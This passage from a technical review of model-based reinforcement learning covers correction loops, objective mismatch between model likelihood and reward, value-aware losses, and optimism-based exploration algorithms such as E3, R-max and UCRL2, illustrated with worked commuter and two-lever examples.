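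Continued exploration can consist of further expert demonstrations, so it need not be reckless. But *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that DAgger must be able to reset the system to states from the exploration distribution. This is easy in a simulator but much harder with a helicopter in flight.

### A good policy or a richer model class

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes Ross and Bagnell's algorithm as the first practical one of its kind with guarantees that hold for any model class. Given enough rounds and an optimizer that plans well, either the loop finds a policy that is good compared with those the exploration data cover, or no model in the class fits the combined data well. In the second case, the engineer needs a richer class. The batch method doesn't provide this diagnosis, because its model can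 fit the data and still produce a bad policy.

The farm track in changeable weather is an example of the second case, because the app's error of 5.5 minutes per trip persists. The engineer should therefore add the weather to the model instead of collecting more of the same data.

In practice, the two cases are harder to tell apart because over long horizons the theorem, like the simulation lemma, requires an extremely good fit. At a discount of 0.99, an average L1 error of 0.01 allows a loss of 99 points out of 100, even if the comparison policy's mismatch factor is 1. An engineer with a model error of 0.01 and a poor policy therefore cannot conclude that the theorem has failed, and may not know how much richer the model class must be.

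An alternative to using a richer class of dynamics models is to train the reward model to compensate for the dynamics model's errors. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* does this by extending a later variant of DAgger. It trains the reward model on states predicted by the dynamics model, paired with the rewards that actually occurred. If the dynamics model always puts a box slightly too far to the left, for example, the reward model can learn to score the misplaced box correctly. The method can then find a good policy even though no dynamics model in the class is accurate.

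The guarantee covers the random mixture of policies, and therefore the best policy in the sequence, which must do at least as well as the average. It doesn't cover the policy from the last round, which most people would want to use. An average loss of one point over 100 rounds could mean 99 perfect rounds and a loss of 100 points in the last. Ross and Bagnell extend the guarantee to the last policy only if the states and actions that successive policies visit settle into a narrow range, which may not happen. They found that the last policy often did just as well, but someone relying on the theorem would have to test the policies in reality or accept the mixture.

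### A simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four control inputs. The simulator served as the real system, and the learned models were linear. One task was to hover under random forces. The other was the "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter flies in a circle with its nose pointing at the centre. Ross and Bagnell gave each method the same amount of data per round and repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

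| Task | Transitions per round | Rounds | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no control delay | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hover, control delay of one step | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Nose-in funnel | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

The helicopter experiments used three exploration distributions: states and actions near the desired flight path, an expert controller's flights, and the expert's flights with added noise. DAgger outperformed batch fitting on all three tasks with every distribution. In each hovering task, batch fitting did well with only one distribution and produced a poor controller with the others. DAgger also eventually beat the expert at hovering. The expert relied on a linear approximation around the hovering position, but noise and delay pushed the helicopter away from that position. DAgger fitted its model to the states the helicopter actually reached.

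With the one-step delay, the next state depends on an earlier command that the model's current state does not contain, so the model class is misspecified. DAgger still learned a good policy. On the hovering tasks, Abbeel and Ng's method, which used the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off. On the funnel it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further demonstrations.

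All methods had equal amounts of data, so this tests where data should come from more cleanly than most of the recent robot experiments do. The task is also much easier, because the models are linear and the simulator allows resets. In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with a planner that improves the policy only along the desired flight path instead of optimizing fully in the model. It learned a better policy from the same amount of data and with less computation. So collecting data wherever the optimizer goes may work better if the optimizer searches less widely.

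### Can every round improve the policy?

Policies can be good on average over the rounds even if some are bad, which is a problem when every policy has to run on a real machine. Two later papers looked for a stronger guarantee, that no round makes the policy worse.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, subtract a penalty from the predicted return so that, for policies close to the previous one, the resulting score never exceeds the real return. The penalty must be zero for a perfect model, and runs of the previous policy must be enough to estimate it. In each round, the algorithm chooses the policy and model that together give the highest score.

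Suppose the previous policy's real return was 30. If the model class contains the true dynamics, the algorithm could keep that policy, choose the true model and score 30. Whatever it chooses must therefore score at least 30, and since the score never exceeds the real return, the new policy also earns at least 30. The proof assumes that the class does contain the true dynamics, that the optimizer solves the joint problem and that the policy changes little in each round. Even then, it guarantees only a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves. The commuter may never switch to the ring road if that counts as a large change.

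The tested program, SLBO (Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization), departs from this theory in two ways. It doesn't limit how far the policy can change, because the models turned out to be accurate some distance from the current policy. It also fits the model without favouring optimistic predictions, because choosing the model and policy jointly tended to make training unstable. On five simulated locomotion tasks, SLBO matched or beat in one million steps the performance that TRPO, a method without a world model, reached in eight million. Since the theorem doesn't apply to SLBO after these changes, the results are good evidence for the program but not for the theorem.

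Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, drop the assumption that the class contains reality. For rewards of at most 1, they prove that the real return of a new policy is at least its predicted return minus

$$C = \frac{2\gamma(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ limits the model's error on the previous policy's states, and $\epsilon_\pi$ limits how much the policy's action probabilities change in any state. Both are measured in total variation, half the L1 difference. A round is certain to improve the policy only if the predicted return rises by more than $C$. At a discount of 0.99, even a model with no error on the old data gives $C$ = 400 if the policy changes by 1%. Returns span only 100 points, so no policy could satisfy this condition.

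Janner and colleagues therefore consider shorter predictions. A "branched rollout" starts from a recorded real state and follows the new policy for $k$ steps in the model. The bound is still best at $k = 0$, where the model isn't used at all, because each additional step adds more uncertainty about the model's predictions than it removes by following the new policy. With a discount close to 1, the added error term is always at least twice the reduction.

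This result is so pessimistic because it assumes that the model's error grows as fast as the policy changes. To measure the actual growth, Janner and colleagues trained models on data from one policy and tested them on later policies without retraining. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models trained on more data. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the new policy's states, another step is worthwhile as long as $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$ exceeds $\epsilon_{m'}$. For example, if $\epsilon_{m'}$ is half of $\epsilon_\pi$ and the discount is 0.99, steps are worthwhile up to about 69. The data therefore don't have to come from exactly the latest policy if the model generalizes well to nearby ones.

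The practical algorithm, MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), uses short rollouts that branch from states recorded under all earlier policies. It omits the penalty $C$ and makes a fixed number of policy updates instead of solving each planning problem exactly. The bound therefore motivates MBPO but doesn't guarantee that it improves. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO learned as much from 300,000 real steps as SAC did from 3 million without a model. SAC is also the method MBPO uses to train its policies. On the one-legged Hopper, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

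Janner and colleagues also checked for exploits by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model with its returns in the simulator that stood in for reality. The two were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. The researchers credit the short rollouts, which give a policy little chance to exploit the model's errors. But MBPO also keeps collecting data from its current policy and refitting the model, so this check does not show how much each measure contributed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends the use of short rollouts by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the length of each rollout accordingly.

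Unlike Ross and Bagnell's method, MBPO does not take half its training data from a fixed exploration distribution. Vemula and colleagues added exploration data each time they refitted the model, and their version learned simulated locomotion tasks from fewer real interactions than the original. However, their exploration data came from an existing dataset, whereas the original MBPO started with 10,000 random samples. Some of the gain may come from better or more data rather than from the balance that the theorem requires.

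## Why can a more accurate model produce worse decisions?

The guarantees in the previous section all depend on the model's average prediction error. Reducing that error at a refit can still lead to worse decisions, because the optimizer uses the model to rank policies, and the ranking can depend on a few predictions that hardly affect the average. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. The mismatch is between training a model to predict the next state and using it to choose the actions that earn the most reward.

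### One tunnel and nine junctions

Suppose the commuter has to cross a river. The bridge always takes 8 minutes. The tunnel takes 12 minutes with a queue and 4 without one, and there is a queue on 80% of days, so it takes 10.4 minutes on average. After crossing the river, the car passes through nine junctions. At each one, it is equally likely to end up in the left or the right lane, and the lane doesn't affect the travel time. The table compares two models, averaging their errors over the ten uncertain transitions of a trip through the tunnel.

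| | Left lane at each junction | Queue in the tunnel | Average L1 error | Predicted tunnel time | Chosen route | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real roads | 50% | 80% | 0 | 10.4 | Bridge | 8 |
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 0.72 | 10.4 | Bridge | 8 |
| Model B | 50% | 20% | 0.12 | 5.6 | Tunnel | 10.4 |

Model B's average error is a sixth of model A's, but B's one error affects the choice of route. The commuter who uses B takes the tunnel, an exploit of that error, and loses 2.4 minutes a day.

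If the learner can represent only these two models, the correction loop doesn't help. Each trip through the tunnel yields one observation of the queue, which is evidence against B, and nine observations of lanes, which are evidence against A. Measured by KL divergence, A's total error is about 4.6 per trip and B's is 0.8. More trips therefore strengthen the evidence for B, the model that leads the commuter to take the tunnel.

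Vemula and colleagues ran the loop on a similar problem, a small decision tree called WideTree in which only the first action matters. One of the two available models was wrong only at the first state, and the other was wrong everywhere else. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, which fits models by likelihood, always ended up with the first model. Their theorem guarantees a good policy only if some model in the class fits the data well, so this result doesn't contradict it. A model that was right about both the queue and the lanes would also lead to choosing the bridge. The mismatch therefore matters when the model class is too limited to match reality, or when there are too few data to identify the right model.

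### High likelihood, low reward

Lambert and colleagues looked for the mismatch in two simulated tasks, cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and half cheetah (a two-legged runner). They trained 1,000 models for the first and 2,400 for the second, and had a planner use each model to control the system. They compared the reward the planner earned with the likelihood the model assigned to three sets of recorded transitions. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that assigned a higher likelihood to expert runs. For transitions spread over the whole state space, likelihood and reward showed no clear relationship.

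The second result is not very surprising, since a competent controller never enters much of the state space, and the model's accuracy there shouldn't matter much. A finding from the cartpole models is more awkward for practitioners. During training on data from the whole state space, the reward peaked at a very different time from when the error on held-out data was lowest. Engineers often keep the version of a model with the lowest held-out error, which here would have meant choosing a worse controller.

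The researchers also built a model that predicts well but performs poorly at control. They started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then used a search algorithm to adjust the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on held-out data fell. The reward dropped to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The actions planned along an expert run stayed much the same except for a peak around the 25th step.

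This proves that a bad model can be very close to a good one, and that likelihood can fail to distinguish them. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because ordinary training doesn't push the reward down. The held-out data also came from runs of the original model. Runs of the altered model would have reached other states, where its errors might have been easier to see, and a correction loop would have collected those runs.

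As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave each training transition a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from an expert run. On cartpole, this improved control when there were few training points, but made the results more variable when there were many. If all the points lay very close to the expert run, control got worse, because the planner strays into states the model had not learned about. The method also requires a near-optimal run in advance, and someone who already has one may not need a model to find it. Weighting transitions by their reward would avoid this requirement, but the model would then learn mostly about states near the goal and too little about the states leading to it.

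### A patch that hardly changes the average

The same arithmetic can keep retraining from removing an exploit. Suppose 50 of 10,000 recorded transitions show the exploit, and the model's error is 1 on those and 0.02 on the rest. The average error is 0.0249. Removing the exploit completely lowers the average to 0.0199. Leaving the exploit in place and reducing the error on the other transitions from 0.02 to 0.014 lowers the average to 0.0189. If the network can't do both, training will favour the second.

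Real recordings can be just as lopsided. In the humanoid experiment, no round added more than an hour of correction data to the 16.5 hours of play, and presumably only part of that hour showed a box moving by itself. How much this imbalance matters depends on the loss. A likelihood loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so if the model gave the real outcome a probability of one in a million, even a few samples would noticeably affect training. A loss averaged over the pixels of a video penalizes such mistakes less, because the box may fill only a small part of each frame.

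Lambert and colleagues saw a related effect on cartpole. They began training with 200 to 20,000 transitions from short random movements near the starting position, and the controller learned more slowly with the larger amounts of this irrelevant data.

One remedy is to give exploit samples more weight. If each of the 50 counts ten times, the refit that removes the exploit has a weighted average error of 0.019 and the other refit has 0.061, so training now favours the first. Resampling has the same effect on average. Sommer and Schilling, for example, drew half of their fine-tuning data from their planners' own runs. With 50 exploit transitions and 9,950 others, an even split would make each exploit transition appear in training 199 times as often as an ordinary one. The network may then memorize the 50 scenes and repeat the error when the box is a different colour. If the model class is limited,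 the extra weight can also create a new exploit elsewhere.

Newer methods calculate the weights from the current policy instead of an expert run. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 46 papers, describes several. One gives more weight to data from policies similar to the current one, because a model trained equally on all past data was found to predict the most recent data worse than the rest. A later method weights each transition by the estimated ratio of its frequency under the current policy to its frequency in the data. In simulated locomotion, it needed fewer real steps than either the first method or MBPO, which doesn't weight its data.

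These weights can undo a patch. Once the optimizer stops using an exploit, recordings of it no longer resemble the current policy's behaviour, so their weight falls. The model may then drift back to its old error, and the optimizer may return to the exploit. A fixed minimum weight for such recordings would be a simple safeguard.

Whatever the weighting, the people running the loop need to measure exploit errors separately, because the average error can fall while the exploit remains. They should set aside whole recordings for testing, rather than single transitions, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a model that has memorized one will seem to predict the next. Lambert and colleagues also found that likelihood tracked reward somewhat better on whole runs than on shuffled transitions. Guo and colleagues' clips of real failures are a good test for exploit errors because they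 show whether the model predicts the wrong outcome, not just how blurred its images are.

Small test sets give only a rough estimate of a model's error rate, though. A model that gets all 20 clips in a test set right could still have a true error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The set also contains only exploits that someone has already found, so it can't replace running the optimizer again.

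### Predicting values instead of states

Weighting changes which transitions count. Value-aware losses change what counts as an error. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from there on. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, a value-aware loss is

$$\Big(V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s''\sim \hat M(s,a)}\big[V(s'')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat M$ is the learned model and $s''$ a next state that it predicts. The model may predict the wrong state at no cost, provided the state is worth the same.

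In the tunnel example, both lanes have the same value, so model A's nine errors add nothing to its loss. At the tunnel, the loss averages 10.2 minutes squared for A and 33.3 for B. A's 10.2 is unavoidable because nobody can foresee the queue on a given day. The learner therefore picks A.

However, nobody knows the true values, which depend on the dynamics that the model is supposed to learn. According to Wei and colleagues, the first method of this kind, from 2017, guarded against the worst possible value function, which made training difficult. Later versions use the latest estimate of the value function. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020) proved that their method's average regret per episode tends to zero even though its targets change with the value estimate.

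The proof requires the model class to contain the true dynamics, so it does not cover misspecified models, for which the mismatch is most serious. It also requires optimism, which means planning with the most favourable model that the data still allow. Optimism mattered in the experiments too. In RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states with the large reward upstream, value targets produced less regret than ordinary fitting when both used optimism. When Ayoub and colleagues replaced optimism with occasional random actions, value targets did worse than ordinary fitting. Perhaps early value estimates miss differences between states that matter later, so a model fitted to them misses those differences too.

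Optimism isn't always necessary. MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games with a value-trained model, had no special exploration method.

A model trained on values is also tied to its task. Model A would be useless to someone who needs to know which lane the car will be in. This is particularly a concern for certification, because if the training values reflect only travel time, nothing in the loss makes the model accurate about crashes.

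### One objective for the model and the policy

Vemula and colleagues arrived at a value-aware loss by asking what determines the gap between the learned policy and a comparison policy. The simulation lemma, applied once to each, gives an answer that includes the comparison policy's value in the model. Nobody can calculate that without knowing the comparison policy, so most methods fall back on the L1 error multiplied by the largest possible value. The new formula uses only the learned policy's value in the model, which is possible to calculate. It splits the gap exactly into three parts:

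- how much better the comparison policy's actions look in the model, at the states which that policy visits in reality;
- the model's error in predicting values where the learned policy goes;
- the same error where the comparison policy goes.

The LAMPS-MM algorithm trains the policy to reduce the first part and the model to reduce the other two. Like Ross and Bagnell's theorem, its guarantee covers the average over all rounds and depends on how well the exploration data cover the comparison policy. The guarantee removes a factor that can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at a discount of 0.99. With a misspecified model the gain may be smaller, because the remaining error term is measured in units of value.

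In WideTree, LAMPS-MM learned to pick the better of the two models more often. It also did well in a linear system whose dynamics changed over time, although every model in the class had fixed dynamics. The cost depended only on the control effort and the final state. LAMPS-MM soon found a simple model that brought the system to the right final state, whereas ordinary fitting improved slowly as it fitted the model to every step. Both problems are small enough to calculate values exactly. This is usually impossible for large problems, and LAMPS, the program behind the locomotion results in the previous section, uses ordinary likelihood.

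Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, went further and gave the model and the policy the same objective. They replace each reward $r$, which must be positive, with

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

where $p$ is the real probability of the next state and $q$ the model's. The expected discounted sum of $\tilde r$ in the model never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. This holds for any model and any policy, so raising the sum raises a guaranteed minimum. The middle term is what deters exploits. Model B gives a clear tunnel a probability of 0.8, when the real figure is 0.2, so every simulated trip through a clear tunnel incurs a penalty of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4.

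Since $p$ is unknown, the method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones and estimates the ratio from its output. The guarantee holds only if this classifier is optimal. In simulated robot tasks, including the middle term in the policy's reward hurt performance because it discouraged exploration. The version used for those tasks therefore omits the term and keeps only the new way of training the model.

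That leaves a policy maximizing ordinary reward in a model trained partly to produce high returns. In a task where a robot arm has to push a puck, the learned model moved the puck towards the arm before the two had touched. This error resembles the humanoid's drifting box, but Eysenbach and colleagues suggest it may help by making the task easier to explore. Their results give this some support, as their practical version beat MBPO on all four tasks in a set of robot manipulation problems and roughly matched it on three locomotion tasks. But the policies ran in the simulator that stood in for reality and kept receiving data from it. Without that correction, the puck's movement towards the arm would simply be an exploit, and the theorem no longer protects against it.

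### Letting one side move slowly

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two objectives separate and control how fast the model and the policy change. They analyse the loop as the two-player game from the first section. Near equilibrium, the model predicts the policy's return accurately, so the policy is not exploiting it, although a better policy may exist.

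The theorem about this equilibrium doesn't explain how to reach it. Fully optimizing both the policy and the model in every round made training unstable, because large policy changes led to states the model hadn't been trained on. Updating both in small steps made training stable enough to succeed eventually, but wasted data. Fully optimizing one while updating the other slowly worked much better, regardless of which was slow.

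The choice between a slow policy and a slow model affects how long a patch lasts. With a slow policy, the model refits quickly to the latest data and can discard the rest. With a slow model, the optimizer searches fully in each round and the model learns from all the data so far, as in the correction loop. When Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of a simulated robot's forearm halfway through training, the slow-policy version recovered faster because it discarded the outdated data. When they moved the goal instead, the slow-model version adapted faster because its model was accurate over a wider area. A loop that must keep old exploits closed seems to need a slow model, unless the robot itself is changing.

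### When ordinary prediction is enough

Rajeswaran and colleagues got these results with an ordinary prediction loss. Their policies trained successfully on simulated runs of hundreds of steps, and on standard locomotion tasks the version that updated the policy slowly needed about half as much data as MBPO. So a mismatch between the two objectives doesn't necessarily do much harm if data collection keeps pace with changes in the policy.

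Several value-aware methods also lose their advantage once the network is large enough. Wei and colleagues describe one that beat maximum likelihood on simulated locomotion when the network had few layers or the state included irrelevant numbers, but otherwise performed about the same. Another, which trains the model to predict how the policy should change, did no better than maximum likelihood on such tasks even with irrelevant numbers added. In Lambert and colleagues' standard cartpole runs, the reward reached its maximum long before the likelihood stopped improving, and the extra accuracy neither helped nor hurt.

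A method can also combine the losses. TD-MPC, which Wei and colleagues review, trains its model to predict values, rewards and a compressed version of the next state together. Using the same settings for every task, it outperformed earlier methods across 104 control tasks, and larger models earned higher returns.

The video models of 2026 are harder to judge. Camera images contain many details that don't affect the task. Such details favoured value-aware losses in some of the small experiments, but networks with a billion parameters have room for many of them. Policies have improved inside these video models, which shows that image prediction can support a correction loop. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, plausible videos sometimes showed an intact robot making the wrong movement, so realistic images are a poor measure of whether a model is fit for choosing actions. To find out whether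 the choice of loss still matters at this scale, researchers could fine-tune one of these models on the same recordings with each kind of loss and run the resulting policies on a robot.

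## Why does optimism make a wrong model correct itself?

Better losses and weights improve the model where the optimizer's policies already go, but they don't lead the optimizer to try new options. The commuter never tried the underrated ring road, and Ross and Bagnell needed a separate exploration distribution to prompt such tests. Optimism doesn't need one, because the optimizer plans with the most favourable model consistent with the data, and these plans lead it to the options that need testing.

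Suppose the app's prediction for any untried road may be wrong by up to 8 points in either direction. An optimistic app adds 8 points to its prediction for each of these roads. If travel times are the same every day, one trip on a road is enough to learn its true score.

| Day | Route | Optimistic prediction | Real return | Shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farm track | 41 | 25 | 16 | 6 |
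| 2 | Main road | 35 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | Ring road | 34 | 31 | 3 | 0 |

From the fourth day on, the ring road has the highest prediction and the driver stays on it. The regret over 250 days is 7, compared with 255 for the ordinary loop. The ordinary loop corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Adding the margin turns the underestimates into overestimates, which the loop can correct.

The general argument is short. Let $\tilde J_n$ be the return that the most favourable model predicts for the policy $\pi_n$ of round $n$. If reality is among the models that the data allow, $\tilde J_n$ cannot be lower than the real return of the best policy $\pi^*$, because the optimizer could have chosen that policy together with the true model. Therefore

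$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n) \;\le\; \tilde J_n - J(\pi_n).$$

The left side is the round's regret, which nobody can measure without knowing the best policy. The right side is the gap between predicted and real return, which people can measure by running the policy, though they may need several runs if the outcome is partly random.

If the gap is small, the policy is nearly optimal, even if the model still contains errors. If the gap is large, the simulation lemma implies that the policy visited states where the favourable model's predictions are wrong. The earlier data were consistent with both these predictions and the correct ones, so they must have included too little about these states. Running the policy has added more data about them.

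### E3 and the explore-or-exploit lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) used an earlier form of this argument for its algorithm E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). E3 divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action there often enough, it counts the state as known.

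E3 then builds a model of the known states only, in which every transition to any other state leads to a single extra state with no exit. It makes two plans in this model. For the exploitation plan, the extra state gives no reward, so all reward must come from known states. For the exploration plan, only the extra state gives reward, so the plan maximizes the probability of leaving the known states. If the exploitation plan's predicted return is close enough to the best possible return, E3 runs that plan. Otherwise it runs the exploration plan. The basic version needs the best possible return as an input, but Kearns and Singh later remove this requirement.

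The explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees that at least one of the two plans is good. Each run of the best policy for the next $T$ steps either stays among the known states or leaves them. If the runs that stay provide all but $\alpha$ of the policy's return, a plan confined to known states can do almost as well. If they provide less, the runs that leave must contribute at least $\alpha$. No run can return more than some maximum $G$, so the probability of leaving is at least $\alpha/G$. For example, if the maximum return is 100 points and the permitted shortfall is 10, E3 can either come within 10 points of the best return or reach an unknown state with a probability of at least 10%. Each state needs only a limited number of visits to become known, so exploration must end.

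### R-max, step by step

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, merged the two plans into one. Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Mark every pair of a state and an action as unknown. In the model, an unknown pair pays the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and leads to a fictitious state that pays $R_{\max}$ forever.
2. Find the policy with the highest predicted return over the next $T$ steps.
3. Run it for $T$ steps, or until a pair becomes known, and record every reward and next state.
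4. After $m$ tries of a pair, replace its fictitious entries with the observed average reward and the observed frequencies of next states, and mark it as known.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the original version, rewards are fixed, so R-max records a pair's reward on the first try and waits only to estimate the transition probabilities. In later descriptions, such as the one in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), R-max also keeps the maximum reward until the $m$th try, which works for rewards that vary by chance too.

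R-max needs no separate rule for when to explore, because its planner treats a high predicted return the same way whether it comes from real rewards or from reaching unknown pairs. The chosen policy's predicted return is at least the best real return, since the model never underestimates the value of an unknown pair. The prediction can exceed the policy's real return only through runs that reach an unknown pair. If the policy's average reward per step falls short of the best by more than $\alpha$, its probability of reaching an unknown pair must therefore be at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$.

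This limits the number of bad runs. With 20 pairs and 185 tries each, R-max can visit unknown pairs at most 3,700 times. Because rewards are at most 1, a run that falls more than 0.1 short of the best average reward has at least a 10% chance of visiting an unknown pair, so the expected number of such runs is at most 37,000. This calculation ignores the small errors that remain in the known pairs.

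Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted a single plan because their proof also covers games against an adversary, who might block any attempt to reach an unknown state. To do that, the adversary has to keep the learner among known states, where the model is accurate and the learner earns what it predicted. According to the paper, researchers had used optimism as a heuristic for years without a theoretical justification.

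The proof's formula requires about 64 trillion tries of each pair for ten states, a horizon of 100 steps, rewards up to 1 and a permitted error of 0.1. Anyone using R-max would have to choose a much smaller $m$ and give up the guarantee.

### What does it cost to test a bad lever?

Suppose a machine has two levers with payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner's model correctly gives the first lever an average payoff of 0.5. The learner has never tried the second lever, so R-max sets its payoff in the model to 1, but the real average is 0.1. The second lever is an exploit because the optimizer ranks it higher only as a result of this error.

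Hoeffding's inequality tells how many pulls are enough to measure the average. The probability that the mean of $n$ independent payoffs is wrong by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. To be within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the learner needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.1^2} \approx 184.4,$$

or 185 pulls. Each pull loses 0.4 compared with the first lever, so the test costs 74 units of return. The learner pays this once. If the learner had instead wrongly assumed that a lever worth 0.9 pays 0.3, it would never pull it and would lose 0.4 in every round. After 185 rounds, it too would have lost 74 units, and the losses would continue.

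Much of the 74-unit loss is unnecessary. The learner only needs to know that the bad lever's average reward is below 0.5, not its value to within 0.1. If the observed mean is 0.1, a 95% margin of less than 0.4 is enough, which takes 12 pulls and loses 4.8 units. To rule out a lever that averages 0.49, the margin must shrink to 0.01. That takes 18,445 pulls and loses about 184 units, although each pull loses only 0.01. Someone who can accept a loss of 0.01 per round could stop much earlier.

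### UCRL2

R-max treats a pair as entirely unknown until the last required try and as entirely known afterwards. UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, narrows the range of possible models gradually. It runs in episodes. At the start of each, it defines a confidence set, which contains every model close enough to the observed averages. If the learner has tried a pair $n$ times by step $t$, the pair's transition probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by an L1 distance of at most

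$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{n}},$$

and a similar margin applies to its average reward. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions in each state and $\delta$ the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as many tries roughly halve the margin.

The planner then chooses the policy and the model from this set that together give the highest average reward. For each state-action pair, it moves as much probability as the margin allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. UCRL2 runs the resulting policy until the number of times it has tried some pair doubles, then starts a new episode.

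Regret here compares the rewards with the best long-run average reward per step, $\rho^*$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, for any number of steps $T$ greater than 1,

$$T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\le\; 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, between 0 and 1. The diameter $D$ measures how hard it is to get around. For any two states, the quickest policy takes at most $D$ steps on average from one to the other.

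Given the optimism argument, the proof only has to limit the gap between predicted and real rewards. If the model predicts the wrong next state, the learner loses at most about $D$ points, because it could reach the predicted state in $D$ steps on average and miss at most one point per step. The loss at each step is therefore roughly $D$ times the margin, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a pair. The sum $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt n$ is less than $2\sqrt n$, so the losses from 10,000 visits to a pair add up to about 200 times the loss from the first visit. Adding up all $SA$ pairs gives a total proportional to $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D$ and by the $\sqrt S$ in the margin gives the bound's $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

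The regret thus grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero. But the constants are large. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is too loose to rule anything out until about 530 million steps, and it guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after about 64 billion. UCRL2's own margin for rewards is also cautious. In the example with two levers, ruling out the bad one with this margin would take more than 200 pulls instead of 12, partly because UCRL2's margins have to hold at every step instead of at one chosen moment.

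Some regret of this kind is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are problems on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, if there are at least ten states and ten actions and $D$ and $T$ are large enough. Their upper bound also improves on R-max's guarantee, which translates into regret that grows at best like $T^{2/3}$. If the best policy beats the second best by a fixed gap $g$ in average reward, UCRL2's expected regret grows only like $\log(T)/g$. Regret can therefore be larger when the gap is small, as with the lever that paid 0.49.

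Later work narrowed the gap between the two bounds. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) replaces the factor $DS$ with $\sqrt{D\Gamma S}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, though it adds a term that matters early on. For episodes of fixed length, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe a simpler algorithm, UCBVI, that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. UCBVI doesn't need to search through a set of models, because it plans in the ordinary fitted model and adds to each pair's reward a bonus that shrinks as the pair is tried more often.

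### Sampling a plausible model

Posterior sampling chooses a model at random instead of taking the most favourable one. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it with the data. At the start of each episode, it draws one model from the updated distribution and follows the best policy for that model.

Given the data, the drawn model has the same distribution as the true one. So the return it predicts for its own best policy equals, on average, the real return of the best policy in the real environment. The expected regret is therefore again the expected gap between the predicted and real returns of the drawn model's best policy, and the rest of the optimism argument applies.

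Suppose the second lever pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the learner starts by considering every payout probability equally likely. It pulls that lever in about half of the first rounds. After ten pulls with one success, it chooses the lever in only about 0.6% of rounds, without anyone setting a number of tries or a margin.

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, prefer posterior sampling for large model classes. The optimistic version of their algorithm has to find the most favourable model, which is computationally intractable even with an approximate planner, whereas posterior sampling plans in one model at a time. They also expect posterior sampling to need less data, because it isn't affected by margins that are wider than necessary, which make an optimistic learner explore too much. The weakness of posterior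 sampling is that its guarantee is an average over the prior, so it means little if the prior gives the true model little or no probability.

### Retraining without optimism

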